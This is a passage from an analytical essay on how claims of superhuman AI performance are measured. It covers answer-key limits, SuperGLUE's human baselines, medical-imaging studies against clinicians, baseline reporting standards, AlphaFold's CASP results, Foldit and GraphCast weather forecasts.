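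The lower limit on the system's true accuracy is its score against a key made by combining several people's labels, usually by majority vote. Xu and colleagues assume that where the key is wrong, the system is at least as likely to give the correct answer as the key's wrong one. If so, the system's true accuracy is at least as high as its score.

If one expert writes the answer key, a perfect system scores 90%, just below the 90.6% limit for people, so the method can't certify even a perfect system. If three such experts decide each answer by majority vote, the key is right 97.2% of the time, and the method can certify any system that is right more than about 93% of the time.

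Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions on questions with known answers. Ten crowd workers looked at 100 computer-generated images and named the most common colour or shape in each. The average worker was right 83.6% of the time on colours and 54.2% on shapes. When another worker was right, these figures rose to 85.0% and 58.6%, consistent with the first assumption. The stronger of two image-recognition systems passed the limit for people once the answer key combined more than four workers' answers on colours, or more than six on shapes.

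They then applied the method to published results on two language tests. SST-2 has 1,821 sentences from film reviews, and three people labelled each one positive or negative. SNLI has 10,000 sentence pairs, and five people judged whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

| Test | Limit for people (strict limit) | System | Score | Confidence that the system is better |
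|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.9% (96.0%) | BERT-large | 94.9% | none |
| SST-2 | 93.9% (96.0%) | StructBERT | 97.1% | 62% |
| SNLI | 87.9% (90.4%) | OpenAI's first GPT model | 89.9% | 93% |
| SNLI | 87.9% (90.4%) | SemBERT | 91.9% | 99.99% |

The confidence figures allow for chance in the choice of test questions and use the lower limit for people. With the strict limit, SemBERT's figure would fall to roughly 70%, though the strict limit is probably too cautious here. On a version of the film review test with five grades instead of two, no system reached the limit. That doesn't show that the systems were worse than people, because a system can be better than people and still not be certified.

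The assumption about wrong keys is harder to accept for SNLI than for the coloured shapes. The image systems learned from computer-generated pictures, so presumably they had no human mistakes to copy. SemBERT learned from crowd workers' labels, so if most workers misjudge a certain kind of sentence, SemBERT may have learned to do the same. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumption on a small set of true answers whenever possible.

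A system trained on people's labels can become better than those people. Xu and colleagues cite 1970 work by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, in which a simple formula fitted to experts' predictions predicted better than the experts did. People apply their own rules inconsistently. A formula that captures the rule leaves out much of that inconsistency, but it keeps the mistakes that are part of the rule.

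"Superhuman" in this work means more accurate than the average person who labelled the data. For SNLI, that person is a crowd worker working quickly rather than a linguist. The method also assumes that every question has one correct answer. If readers honestly differ over whether a review is mildly positive or neutral, it is unclear what would make a system better than all of them.

### SuperGLUE

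The best-known claims of superhuman language understanding were about SuperGLUE, a set of ten English-language tasks published in 2019. In January 2021 Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3 overall, compared with 89.8 for people. AI Index (2021), Stanford University's annual survey of the field, reported that systems had reached human level on SuperGLUE.

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, went back to how the human scores had been obtained. (NLU is natural language understanding.) By then the best systems led on six of the ten tasks. Five of the tasks show how the testing of people varied:

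| Task | People | Best system | How people took the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 89.0 | 92.4 | Majority vote of five workers on 100 questions, $23.75 an hour |
| MultiRC: questions that draw on several sentences | 81.8 | 89.6 | Majority vote of four native speakers on all 166 items, pay not stated |
| ReCoRD: reading with common sense | 91.7 | 96.4 | Crowd workers, $3.60 an hour |
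| RTE: whether one text implies another | 93.6 | 96.0 | Majority vote of five workers on 500 of 3,000 items, $17 an hour |
| WiC: whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 80.0 | 77.7 | Average of individual scores on 300 of 1,400 items |

The systems answered every question in each test, but on most tasks people answered only a sample. On BoolQ, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the test. A score of 89% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so a different sample could easily have removed most of the best system's lead. SuperGLUE's overall score averages eight of the tasks, so an error of 3 points on BoolQ alone would shift it by about 0.4 points, compared with DeBERTa's overall lead of 0.5.

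Even a fairly large sample of questions may be harder or easier than the ones the system faces. In *superhuman isn't well specified*, an online discussion, one participant points out that average crowd workers solve about 76% of the practice puzzles in ARC-AGI but about 64% of the puzzles used for evaluation. A system that solved 70% of the evaluation puzzles would be above average on those puzzles, but would seem below average if someone compared its score with the 76% figure.

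Combining people's answers also changes the score a system has to beat. Five independent experts who are each right 90% of the time would be right 99.1% of the time by majority vote, so the same people could supply a human baseline of 90% or 99%. The human baseline is an individual's score on WiC and a panel's on BoolQ, and SuperGLUE's overall human score averages both kinds. SQuAD 1.1, a separate reading test, measured human performance by checking one worker's answer against other workers' answers, which probably made people look worse than they were.

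Pay and instructions may have lowered some of the human scores. Declerck and colleagues suggest that paying workers $3.60 an hour helps to explain the large gap on ReCoRD. The workers on SQuAD 1.1 earned $9 an hour and were advised to answer five questions every two minutes. For other tasks, workers first practised on 20 or 30 examples, and only those who did well enough continued. Developers, by contrast, spend months improving a system for a test like this.

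Some answers in the key were wrong. One passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but according to the key, it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. Another question asks what affects a change in an object's motion, and the key accepts "Mass of the object" but rejects "The object's mass". A careful reader will lose a mark on each of these, but a system may match the key by picking up accidental patterns that the test shares with its training data.

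Declerck and colleagues describe several cases in which systems relied on such patterns, which people taking a test for the first time have not had the chance to learn. On some tests of whether one sentence implies another, programs did surprisingly well without seeing the first sentence, because crowd workers who had to invent a contradiction often added a word such as "not". On the WebQuestions test, the language model BART correctly answered 76% of the questions it had seen in training, but less than 2% of those where neither the question nor the answer had appeared there.

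They conclude that there was no real evidence either that language models were superhuman or that people were still better. This is a fair reading of the SuperGLUE results, because most of the faults they list lowered the human scores by an amount nobody had measured. We can infer little from it about the language models of 2026, which are far stronger. In early 2023 the systems that led on SuperGLUE had extra training on its tasks. ChatGPT, which had no such training, scored below people on two of them, with 86.8 on BoolQ and 64.6 on WiC.

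Declerck and colleagues also want a system to explain its answers before anyone calls it superhuman. That requirement is reasonable for claims about understanding but too strict for claims about performance in general, since Stockfish plays better chess than any person without explaining its moves.

### Doctors and medical images

Researchers have made more claims of this kind about medical images than about almost anything else, mostly for narrow systems that look for one disease in one type of image. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 studies, published between 2010 and June 2019, that compared such a system with doctors. Sixty-one of the abstracts described the system as at least comparable to the doctors, including 23 that called it superior.

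The median number of experts in the comparison was four. A system that is better than only 47% of specialist doctors would still beat four randomly chosen ones about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Beating four specialists is therefore good evidence that a system is about average or better, but very little evidence that it is better than every specialist.

Nagendran and colleagues rated 58 of the 81 studies as having a high risk of bias, meaning that a flaw in the design or analysis could have distorted the result. Only nine studies were prospective (the researchers planned the comparison before collecting the cases), and only six tested the system in real clinical work. Outsiders could rarely check the results, because the data were unavailable for 95% of the studies and the code for 93%.

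*Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of 535 papers from 2015 to 2019, classed 98% of them as retrospective, meaning that they used existing records. Old images are convenient because the researchers already know what happened to the patients. But someone has to choose which images to include, and doctors who label images for a study do not work as they would in a clinic.

The problem of relying on one expert's answer key also occurs in practice. *Deep Learning in Diagnosis of Dental Anomalies and Diseases* found 21 studies that compared AI with people. In some of them, one expert had labelled all the reference images, and in others a researcher had labelled them instead of an expert. A system in such a study could look worse than a dentist because it was right more often when the labels were wrong, or better because it had learned the labeller's habits.

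Comparison groups were larger in *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a review of 56 cancer studies. Most compared the system with clinicians, averaging 12 per study and ranging from 1 to 109. A few large studies can raise an average sharply, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier median of four. The review also included only systems tested on data from outside the original study, so its studies were probably better than most.

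Which doctors take part matters as much as how many. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, which covers skin cancer, concludes that AI assistance helps doctors, especially non-specialists. It cites a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed more accurately with this assistance and generalists improved the most. A system can therefore greatly help a family doctor without being better than a dermatologist.

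Randomised trials are much stronger evidence than a comparison on old images, because chance decides which patients the system assesses. Nagendran and colleagues found only two with published results. In one, 350 children at eye clinics in China were assessed for cataracts either by an AI system or by senior consultants:

| | AI system, earlier non-randomised test | AI system, randomised trial | Senior consultants, randomised trial |
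|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 98% | 87% | 99% |
| Correct treatment recommendation | 93% | 71% | 97% |

In the clinic, the system made about thirteen times as many wrong diagnoses as the consultants did, although on the earlier figures someone could have called it nearly as good as a consultant. It was faster, taking 2.8 minutes per diagnosis compared with 8.5, and patients were slightly more satisfied with it. One trial of one system can't show how most systems would do, but it does show that a system can do much worse in ordinary use than in tests.

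### Reading an image and doing a radiologist's job

The systems in these studies usually received only an image, and Nagendran and colleagues note that they did not typically get the patient's age, sex or medical history. Withholding the same information from the doctors makes the comparison equal, but doctors normally use that information. A radiologist at work can also look up last year's scan or phone the surgeon who requested the new one.

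A study also fixes the question in advance. If a chest X-ray shows a tumour but no collapsed lung, a system that looks only for collapsed lungs will answer "no", and the study will count this as correct. A radiologist who gave the same answer and didn't mention the tumour would have made a serious mistake. A system that found collapsed lungs better than every radiologist would be superhuman at that task, but it still could not do most of a radiologist's job, which also includes choosing the right scan, noticing problems nobody asked about and advising other doctors.

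Test scores can mislead about the task itself when disease is rarer in the clinic than in the test. Suppose a system correctly identifies 90% of patients who have a disease and 90% of those who do not. If half of the patients in the test have the disease, 90% of the system's alarms are correct. If only 10 of 1,000 patients in a screening programme have it, the system raises the alarm for 9 of them and for 99 of the 990 healthy patients, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct, although its accuracy is still 90%. For this reason, the dental review criticises studies that report accuracy alone.

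Deciding what to do can also be harder than interpreting an image. In the cataract trial, the system was 87% accurate at diagnosis but 71% accurate at recommending treatment. When the correct recommendation was presumably to wait, the system gave it for only 44% of the children, while the consultants gave it for all of them.

Burden argues that the purpose of an evaluation is to predict how a system will do once people use it. By that standard, the most useful medical studies compare whole workflows, such as doctors working with a program and doctors working without it. In the other published trial that Nagendran and colleagues found, 1,058 patients had a colonoscopy, some with a program that alerted the doctor whenever it detected a polyp. Doctors found adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer, in 29% of patients examined with the program and 20% of those examined without it. This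 is good evidence that the program helps. It doesn't show whether the program alone is better than a doctor alone, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the program has little need to know that.

### What a human baseline should report

Several groups have published lists of what researchers should disclose about such comparisons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for tests of what AI models know about chemical and biological hazards, has some of the most detailed requirements for human baselines. Developers who compare a model with people should state:

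- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them;
- how the people scored, with a reason if the summary figure is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's;
- how the people's test differed from the model's;
- what conditions the people worked under, including which resources they could use.

For SuperGLUE's BoolQ task, such a statement would have shown that the human score was a majority vote of crowd workers who had passed a practice round, and that they answered 100 of the questions while the systems answered all of them. Leaderboard readers could then have seen how little a half-point lead meant. Declerck and colleagues would add the hourly pay, the instructions and each person's answers, so that others can recalculate the baseline for the best person, the average person or a panel.

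*Evaluation Cards* (2026) applies to AI evaluations more generally. It calls for evaluators to define what counts as a correct answer, explain why the answer key is valid, and try out the test and calibrate its baselines before using it. Explaining why the key is valid matters most when a system may be better than the people who wrote the key. In medicine, *Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* describes the CONSORT-AI guidelines for reports of randomised trials and the SPIRIT-AI guidelines for trial plans.

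Researchers and companies follow these lists unevenly. *Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence* examined 27 studies, from 2011 to 2024, of systems that detect swelling at the back of the eye. Most of the studies fell short of CLAIM, a reporting checklist for AI in medical imaging, and most left out clinical and demographic information about the patients. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked the reports that three leading AI developers published in spring 2025 against STREAM. All three developers included some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report.

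A weak baseline, such as one based on only four doctors, is still weak when the study describes it fully. STREAM also allows tests without any human comparison, but the developer then has to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and give readers another point of reference, such as the scores of earlier models or the judgement of experts.

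## Tasks that no person does unaided

Researchers can test doctors on scans and Go players at Go, but there is no obvious group of people to test on protein structures. A chain of 300 amino acids has about 2,400 heavy atoms, and AlphaFold gives three coordinates for each, so one prediction contains about 7,200 numbers. In principle, a person could do AlphaFold's arithmetic with pencil and paper, but a prediction probably takes more than a trillion steps, and a trillion steps at one per second would take about 32,000 years.

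Morris and colleagues rank AlphaFold above the world's top scientists but don't specify what the scientists were doing or which software they had. AlphaFold could be compared with other groups that predict structures, people who fold proteins by eye, laboratory experiments, or experts who use AlphaFold.

### The 2020 contest

AlphaFold 2 entered the fourteenth round of CASP in 2020. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, an account by scientists who helped to judge the round, reports that its median GDT_TS was 92.4, above the 90 that CASP treats as competitive with experiment. Even on the hardest proteins, it usually scored above 80, which means that most details were right. The second-best predictions for those proteins scored below 60 and got only the overall arrangement of the chain right.

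CASP ranks groups by z-scores, which here compare each group with the average of all groups rather than with a human average. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports a total z-score of 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the closest of the 145 other entries, with averages of 2.65 and 1.00. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* identifies the runner-up as BAKER, biochemist David Baker's group.

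A z-score also depends on how well everyone else does. Suppose a system scores 92 on a protein when the average group scores 60, with a standard deviation of 12. Its z-score is 2.67. If the other groups then adopt similar software and average 88, with a standard deviation of 3, a score of 92 gives a z-score of 1.33. The totals from 2020 therefore measure AlphaFold 2's lead over the methods of that year.

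The lead was so large that one assessor, Nick Grishin, told colleagues that group 427 had either nearly solved the folding problem or cheated. Andrei Lupas's laboratory could check. It had X-ray data for one of the proteins, a membrane receptor from a single-celled organism, but had never worked out the structure, so nobody could have leaked it. X-ray detectors record the brightness of the scattered waves but not their phase (how the waves line up), and researchers need both to reconstruct a molecule. A sufficiently accurate model of the protein can supply the missing phases, and AlphaFold 2's model was accurate enough. It scored about 80, compared with about 55 for the next best. Lupas told *Nature* that the model gave his team the structure in half an hour, after a decade of trying.

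### "Human" and "server" groups

CASP has two kinds of entrant, server groups and human groups. A server group must use a fully automatic program and return each prediction within 72 hours, without seeing any other group's predictions. A human group has more time, may intervene by hand, and may look at the servers' predictions first. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* gives the human groups' deadline as two weeks for most proteins, while *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* gives CASP's deadline as three weeks. The groups registered for the 2026 round included 195 expert groups and 74 servers, by CASP's count.

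"Human" groups also rely on computers, normally running prediction programs and deciding what to do with the output. AlphaFold 2 entered as a human group, according to *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*. *Applying and Improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (2021) describes how Jumper and colleagues ran the system with some intervention during the contest and later improved it until it did equally well without any. Human help was therefore not the main reason for its accuracy, although the later automatic runs were not blind, because the experimental structures were public by then.

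The 2020 result is the best evidence for the claim by Morris and colleagues. Many of the groups that AlphaFold 2 beat included leading scientists, who had weeks to work on each protein and could use any software available to them. The result does not show how AlphaFold 2 compares with scientists working unaided, because none entered.

### Folding proteins by eye

Some people have tried to fold proteins by intuition. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, Baker recalls that his laboratory once ran Rosetta, its prediction program, on volunteers' computers. A screen saver showed each volunteer the protein folding, and some wrote in to say they could do better. Baker and a computer scientist turned this idea into Foldit, an online game in which players pull and twist a protein on the screen. They score more points for shapes with lower estimated energy, since real proteins tend to settle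 into low-energy shapes.

In 2010, Seth Cooper and colleagues tested Foldit players against Rosetta on ten proteins whose structures were not yet public. The players' best solutions were clearly more accurate than Rosetta's on five proteins, about equally accurate on three, and less accurate on two. The players did especially well when a chain needed a large rearrangement to bury its water-repelling parts. But if each side were equally likely to win each of the seven proteins with a clear winner, the players would still win at least five about 23% of the time. The players also had help from Foldit itself, which recalculates the energy after each move and can make small adjustments automatically.

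Later puzzles suggest that players are better at fitting a protein chain to measurements than at predicting its shape without them. *Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists* describes two puzzles about one protein from the 2018 round of CASP. Players could not get close to the true shape when they started with only the predictions of automatic servers, but they found it when they also had an electron microscope map showing roughly where the atoms were.

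*Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* describes a contest to build a model of a yeast protein from an X-ray map. The competitors were 469 Foldit players, two trained crystallographers, 61 undergraduates and two automatic programs. A team of players produced the most accurate model when the organisers left out the disordered parts of the chain. Players rely on automation to some extent even in these fitting tasks. *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* describes 58 puzzles about rebuilding published structures, in which some of the winning solutions came entirely from scripts and other automatic tools.

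These experiments did not compare people with AlphaFold. Foldit players did slightly better than the 2010 version of Rosetta, and ten years later Rosetta's developers finished far behind AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold would very probably beat Foldit players at predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, but this inference relies on two contests held a decade apart, and the first was close.

### Agreement with experiment

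When a predicted protein structure matches an experimental one, the match shows that the prediction is accurate, but not that the system outperformed a person. Experimenters determine the structure from measurements of the protein itself rather than predicting it, and their result serves as the answer key for judging predictions.

Agreement with experiment also has a ceiling, because the experimental structure contains errors. Suppose its atoms are typically 0.3 ångströms from their true positions, and the prediction's atoms are 0.4 ångströms out, in unrelated directions. The typical distance between the two is

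√(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 ångströms.

A perfect prediction would still appear to be off by 0.3 ångströms. Near this limit, real improvements hardly change the measured distance. If the prediction's true error fell from 0.2 to 0.1 ångströms, the measured distance would fall only from 0.36 to 0.32.

According to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, the best predictions of single protein chains in CASP, the recurring assessment of structure prediction, came slightly closer to experiment between 2020 and 2022 but hardly any closer in 2024, even though AlphaFold 3 had appeared. The prediction methods may simply have stopped improving. But Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* that predictions agree less well with experimental structures that have physically implausible features, so some of the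 disagreement probably comes from the experiments.

Proteins also bend and shift with their surroundings, so two good experiments on the same protein can give slightly different shapes. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, judged AlphaFold's predictions against this variation. They compared the predictions with published crystal structures, then compared pairs of crystal structures in which the same protein was packed differently.

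| | AlphaFold and an experiment | Two experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Median difference between main chains | 1.0 ångströms | 0.6 ångströms |
| Side chains in a different position | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains that clearly contradict the measurements | 7% | 2% |

AlphaFold's side-chain figures cover only residues it predicted with moderate to high confidence. By all three measures, a second experiment agreed with the first much better than AlphaFold did.

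Terwilliger and colleagues also compared 102 predictions with maps of electron density, which show where the X-ray measurements place the atoms, so that they didn't have to assume any finished structure was correct. The average correlation with the maps was 0.56 for AlphaFold's predictions and 0.86 for the published structures. AlphaFold had helped to produce the maps, so any bias should have been in its favour. Part of the gap came from slight distortion over long distances, and warping the predictions to remove it raised the correlation to 0.67.

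AlphaFold's confidence scores, which run from 0 to 100, identify many of its errors but not all. At residues with a confidence above 90, the median error was 0.6 ångströms, and 10% of residues were more than 2 ångströms out. Below 70, the median error was 3.5 ångströms, and 77% were more than 2 ångströms out. Only 36% of the residues in human proteins score above 90, partly because many human proteins have regions with no fixed shape.

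An error of 1 ångström makes little difference to someone comparing distantly related proteins, but it could mislead a chemist who is fitting a drug into a protein's binding pocket. The important parts of a protein are no less prone to error. Of 733 residues that the original publications had mentioned by name, 7% contradicted the measurements, the same proportion as among residues in general.

AlphaFold has occasionally done better than experimenters. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* discusses three proteins from the 2020 contest that laboratories had studied by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which gives information about the distances between atoms. For two of them, AlphaFold 2's prediction fitted the NMR data at least as well as the structure experimenters had built from those data. Its prediction for the third, a very mobile protein,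 fitted less well.

The NMR comparison does measure AlphaFold against people, because building a structure from NMR data takes judgement. On two proteins, AlphaFold equalled or beat them without seeing the data. Two proteins are far too few for a general claim, but testers could extend the method to many more. It also avoids the ceiling, because testers judge both structures against the measurements.

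### Experts who use AlphaFold

Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code in 2021, so CASP groups could use it from the next round on. An expert who has AlphaFold can always submit its output unchanged and tie with it. AlphaFold alone can beat such experts only if they make its predictions worse. A comparison with them is therefore more useful for measuring how much people can still add:

value added by experts = score of experts with AlphaFold − score of AlphaFold alone

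No group stood out in the 2022 round, CASP15. Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues (2023), in *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*, report that most of the best-scoring groups used AlphaFold 2 in some way. Many took special care to find more related sequences to use as its input.

At CASP16 in 2024, 125 human groups and 36 servers predicted the structures of single protein chains. The top three entries all came from Jianyi Yang's laboratory and built on AlphaFold 2 and 3. The laboratory often removed the floppy parts of a protein and gave AlphaFold only a fragment, much as experimenters trim a protein before studying it. Yuan and colleagues found that the laboratory's lead was statistically significant, but for most proteins nearly every group produced a good model and the differences were minimal.

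For *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, Elofsson (2025) entered the standard AlphaFold 3 web server in the same round and intervened as little as possible. The server's first-choice predictions for single domains (compact parts of a chain) had an average GDT_TS of 87.1, compared with about 85.5 for two entries based on AlphaFold 2. Its score was close to that of Yang-Server, the Yang laboratory's automatic entry. Each group could submit five models per protein. When only the best of the five counted, Yang-Server had a clearer lead, almost entirely because of two domains.

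Elofsson also tried to improve on the server himself by running it more often, inspecting the results and choosing the models he thought best. This brought no significant improvement, so an experienced structural biologist added almost nothing for single chains. The Yang laboratory added a little, but Yang-Server did so without anyone intervening in individual predictions. Its advantage came from decisions people made when they designed it.

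Experts have more to add when predicting protein complexes. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* concludes that the top groups significantly outperformed the default versions of AlphaFold. These groups improved the input sequences, worked with fragments, and generated huge numbers of models to select from.

The last of these methods depends mainly on computing power. Elofsson found that AlphaFold 2 did about as well as the AlphaFold 3 server on complexes when a program called MassiveFold ran it thousands of times per target. If an expert group generates 8,000 models and the default system generates five, comparing their results does not show how much the experts' judgement contributed. A fairer test would give an automatic system as much computing power as the experts used.

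In at least one case, people's knowledge of biology clearly helped. AlphaFold 3 tends to predict a bent shape for the long tail fibre of a virus that infects bacteria, and a group called MULTICOM first submitted a bent model. Such fibres are usually straight, so the group later predicted the fibre in three overlapping pieces, each of which came out straight, and joined them at the overlaps. Yuan and colleagues describe the result as a large improvement.

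Human guidance matters even more in predicting the structure of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds into complicated shapes. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* found that automatic predictions had improved but were still worse than those guided by people. Nobody calculates an RNA molecule's coordinates unaided either, so a program can do a task that no unaided person can do and still be worse at it than experts with software.

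The latest round, CASP17, ended in late 2026. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment* (2026) concentrated on areas where current methods often fail, such as antibodies bound to their targets, large complexes, and proteins with few known relatives. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first for single chains in both the combined score and the accuracy of the overall structure. According to Mao and Yang, the team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines side by side on a supercomputer and picks the best of the resulting models. Their article relies on information from the supercomputer centre. It does not compare the team with default AlphaFold, so it does not show how much the team added.

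AlphaFold is superhuman at predicting the structures of single protein chains if people may use only the tools that existed before it. If they may also use AlphaFold, it is not superhuman, because the best groups equal it on single chains and beat it on complexes. A biologist may care more that, for most single chains, hiring an expert to improve on AlphaFold's default prediction would gain very little.

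### Calculators and weather forecasts

A calculator is easier to judge than AlphaFold because people can do its task unaided. Competitors at the Mental Calculation World Cup multiply eight-digit numbers in their heads, so one can time them and count their mistakes. A calculator is faster and more accurate. Experts also have less to contribute when they use a calculator than when they use AlphaFold, because a person adds nothing to a calculator's answers.

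Weather forecasting is more like protein structure prediction. Anyone can guess from the sky whether it will rain, but a global forecast gives temperature, wind and pressure at many heights all over the world. In a 1922 book, the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described spending about six weeks calculating by hand how the weather changed over six hours in part of Europe. He calculated that the pressure rose by 145 hectopascals, when it had hardly changed. He estimated that keeping pace with the world's weather would take 64,000 people.

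Computers now do calculations of this kind several times a day. Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a system called GraphCast on 39 years of past weather. In *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (2023), they compared it with HRES, the leading physics-based program of the time, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GraphCast was more accurate on about 90% of the 1,380 combinations of weather variable, height and forecast lead time they tested. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip.

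GraphCast is superhuman compared with Lewis Fry Richardson, who calculated a weather forecast by hand, but so are the physics program HRES and much cruder programs from decades earlier. The term doesn't capture what was new in 2023, when a learned system overtook a physics program.

The margin also needs to be interpreted with some care, because GraphCast's training data and starting conditions come from physics programs that turn scattered observations into a complete picture of the atmosphere. The usual error measure also favours blurred forecasts. A sharp forecast that puts a storm 100 kilometres from its true position is counted as wrong in both places. A forecast that spreads a weaker storm over both can score better, although it may be less useful to someone deciding whether to close a port.

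Experts also add measurable value to weather forecasts. According to US National Weather Service figures cited in Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the agency's forecasters, working with computer forecasts, were about 25% more accurate on rain and snow than the computers alone, and about 10% more accurate on temperature. The programs were then far better than unaided people, but experts could still improve on them considerably. These figures predate GraphCast, and forecasters may add less now.

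### Whether "superhuman" still applies

Under Morris and colleagues' definition, a system is superhuman at any task it can do that no person can. One argument for this is that it treats easy and hard versions of a task consistently. A calculator is superhuman at multiplying eight-digit numbers, which a few people can do in their heads. Nobody can do this with 1,000-digit numbers, and it would be odd to stop calling the calculator superhuman when its advantage is even greater. The label is also useful as a warning that no unaided person can take over if the system fails, or check its answer by redoing the work.

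But this sets a very low bar for proteins. An unaided person who wrote down coordinates for a chain would probably score about as well as chance, a TM-score of around 0.17. A program that averaged 0.26, as GPT-6.2 did in OpenAI's test, would then be superhuman, although it would usually get the fold wrong. The programs that AlphaFold 2 far outperformed in 2020 would also be superhuman.

Others could argue that "superhuman" has no meaning for such tasks. The word implies a comparison with people, and without human results, a system's score can't be given as a human percentile or compared with a human average. A refrigerator keeps milk colder than any person could, but nobody calls it superhuman at cooling. Avoiding the word also prevents the common mistake of assuming that a superhuman system is reliable. Suppose a program predicts the exact dates of earthquakes, which no seismologist can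 do, and is right slightly more often than chance. Calling it superhuman would make it sound reliable, even though it is almost always wrong.

Under this view, it is hard to decide which tasks are outside human ability. Richardson did calculate a forecast, though a very bad one, and Foldit players do fold proteins. People can attempt almost anything with enough time and a few tools, and CASP has recorded the results of experts with tools since 1994. Human performance at predicting protein structures is undefined only if people must work without software, which no scientist would normally do.

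The remaining option is to drop the word "superhuman" and state what the system was compared with and by how much it won. For example, AlphaFold 2's total z-score in 2020 was 2.6 times that of the next group, in a contest where experts could use any software available to them. GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of the forecast targets tested. With dates attached, such statements remain true when rivals improve. They also work whether the rival is a person, a program or a team of people using software.

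This approach is less convenient than a single word such as "superhuman". A z-score for proteins and a share of weather measurements are in different units, so nobody could use them to count the fields in which machines have overtaken people. A developer could also choose a weak rival and report a large margin, and only readers who knew the field well would notice. "Outperforms 100% of humans" at least sets the same standard for everyone.
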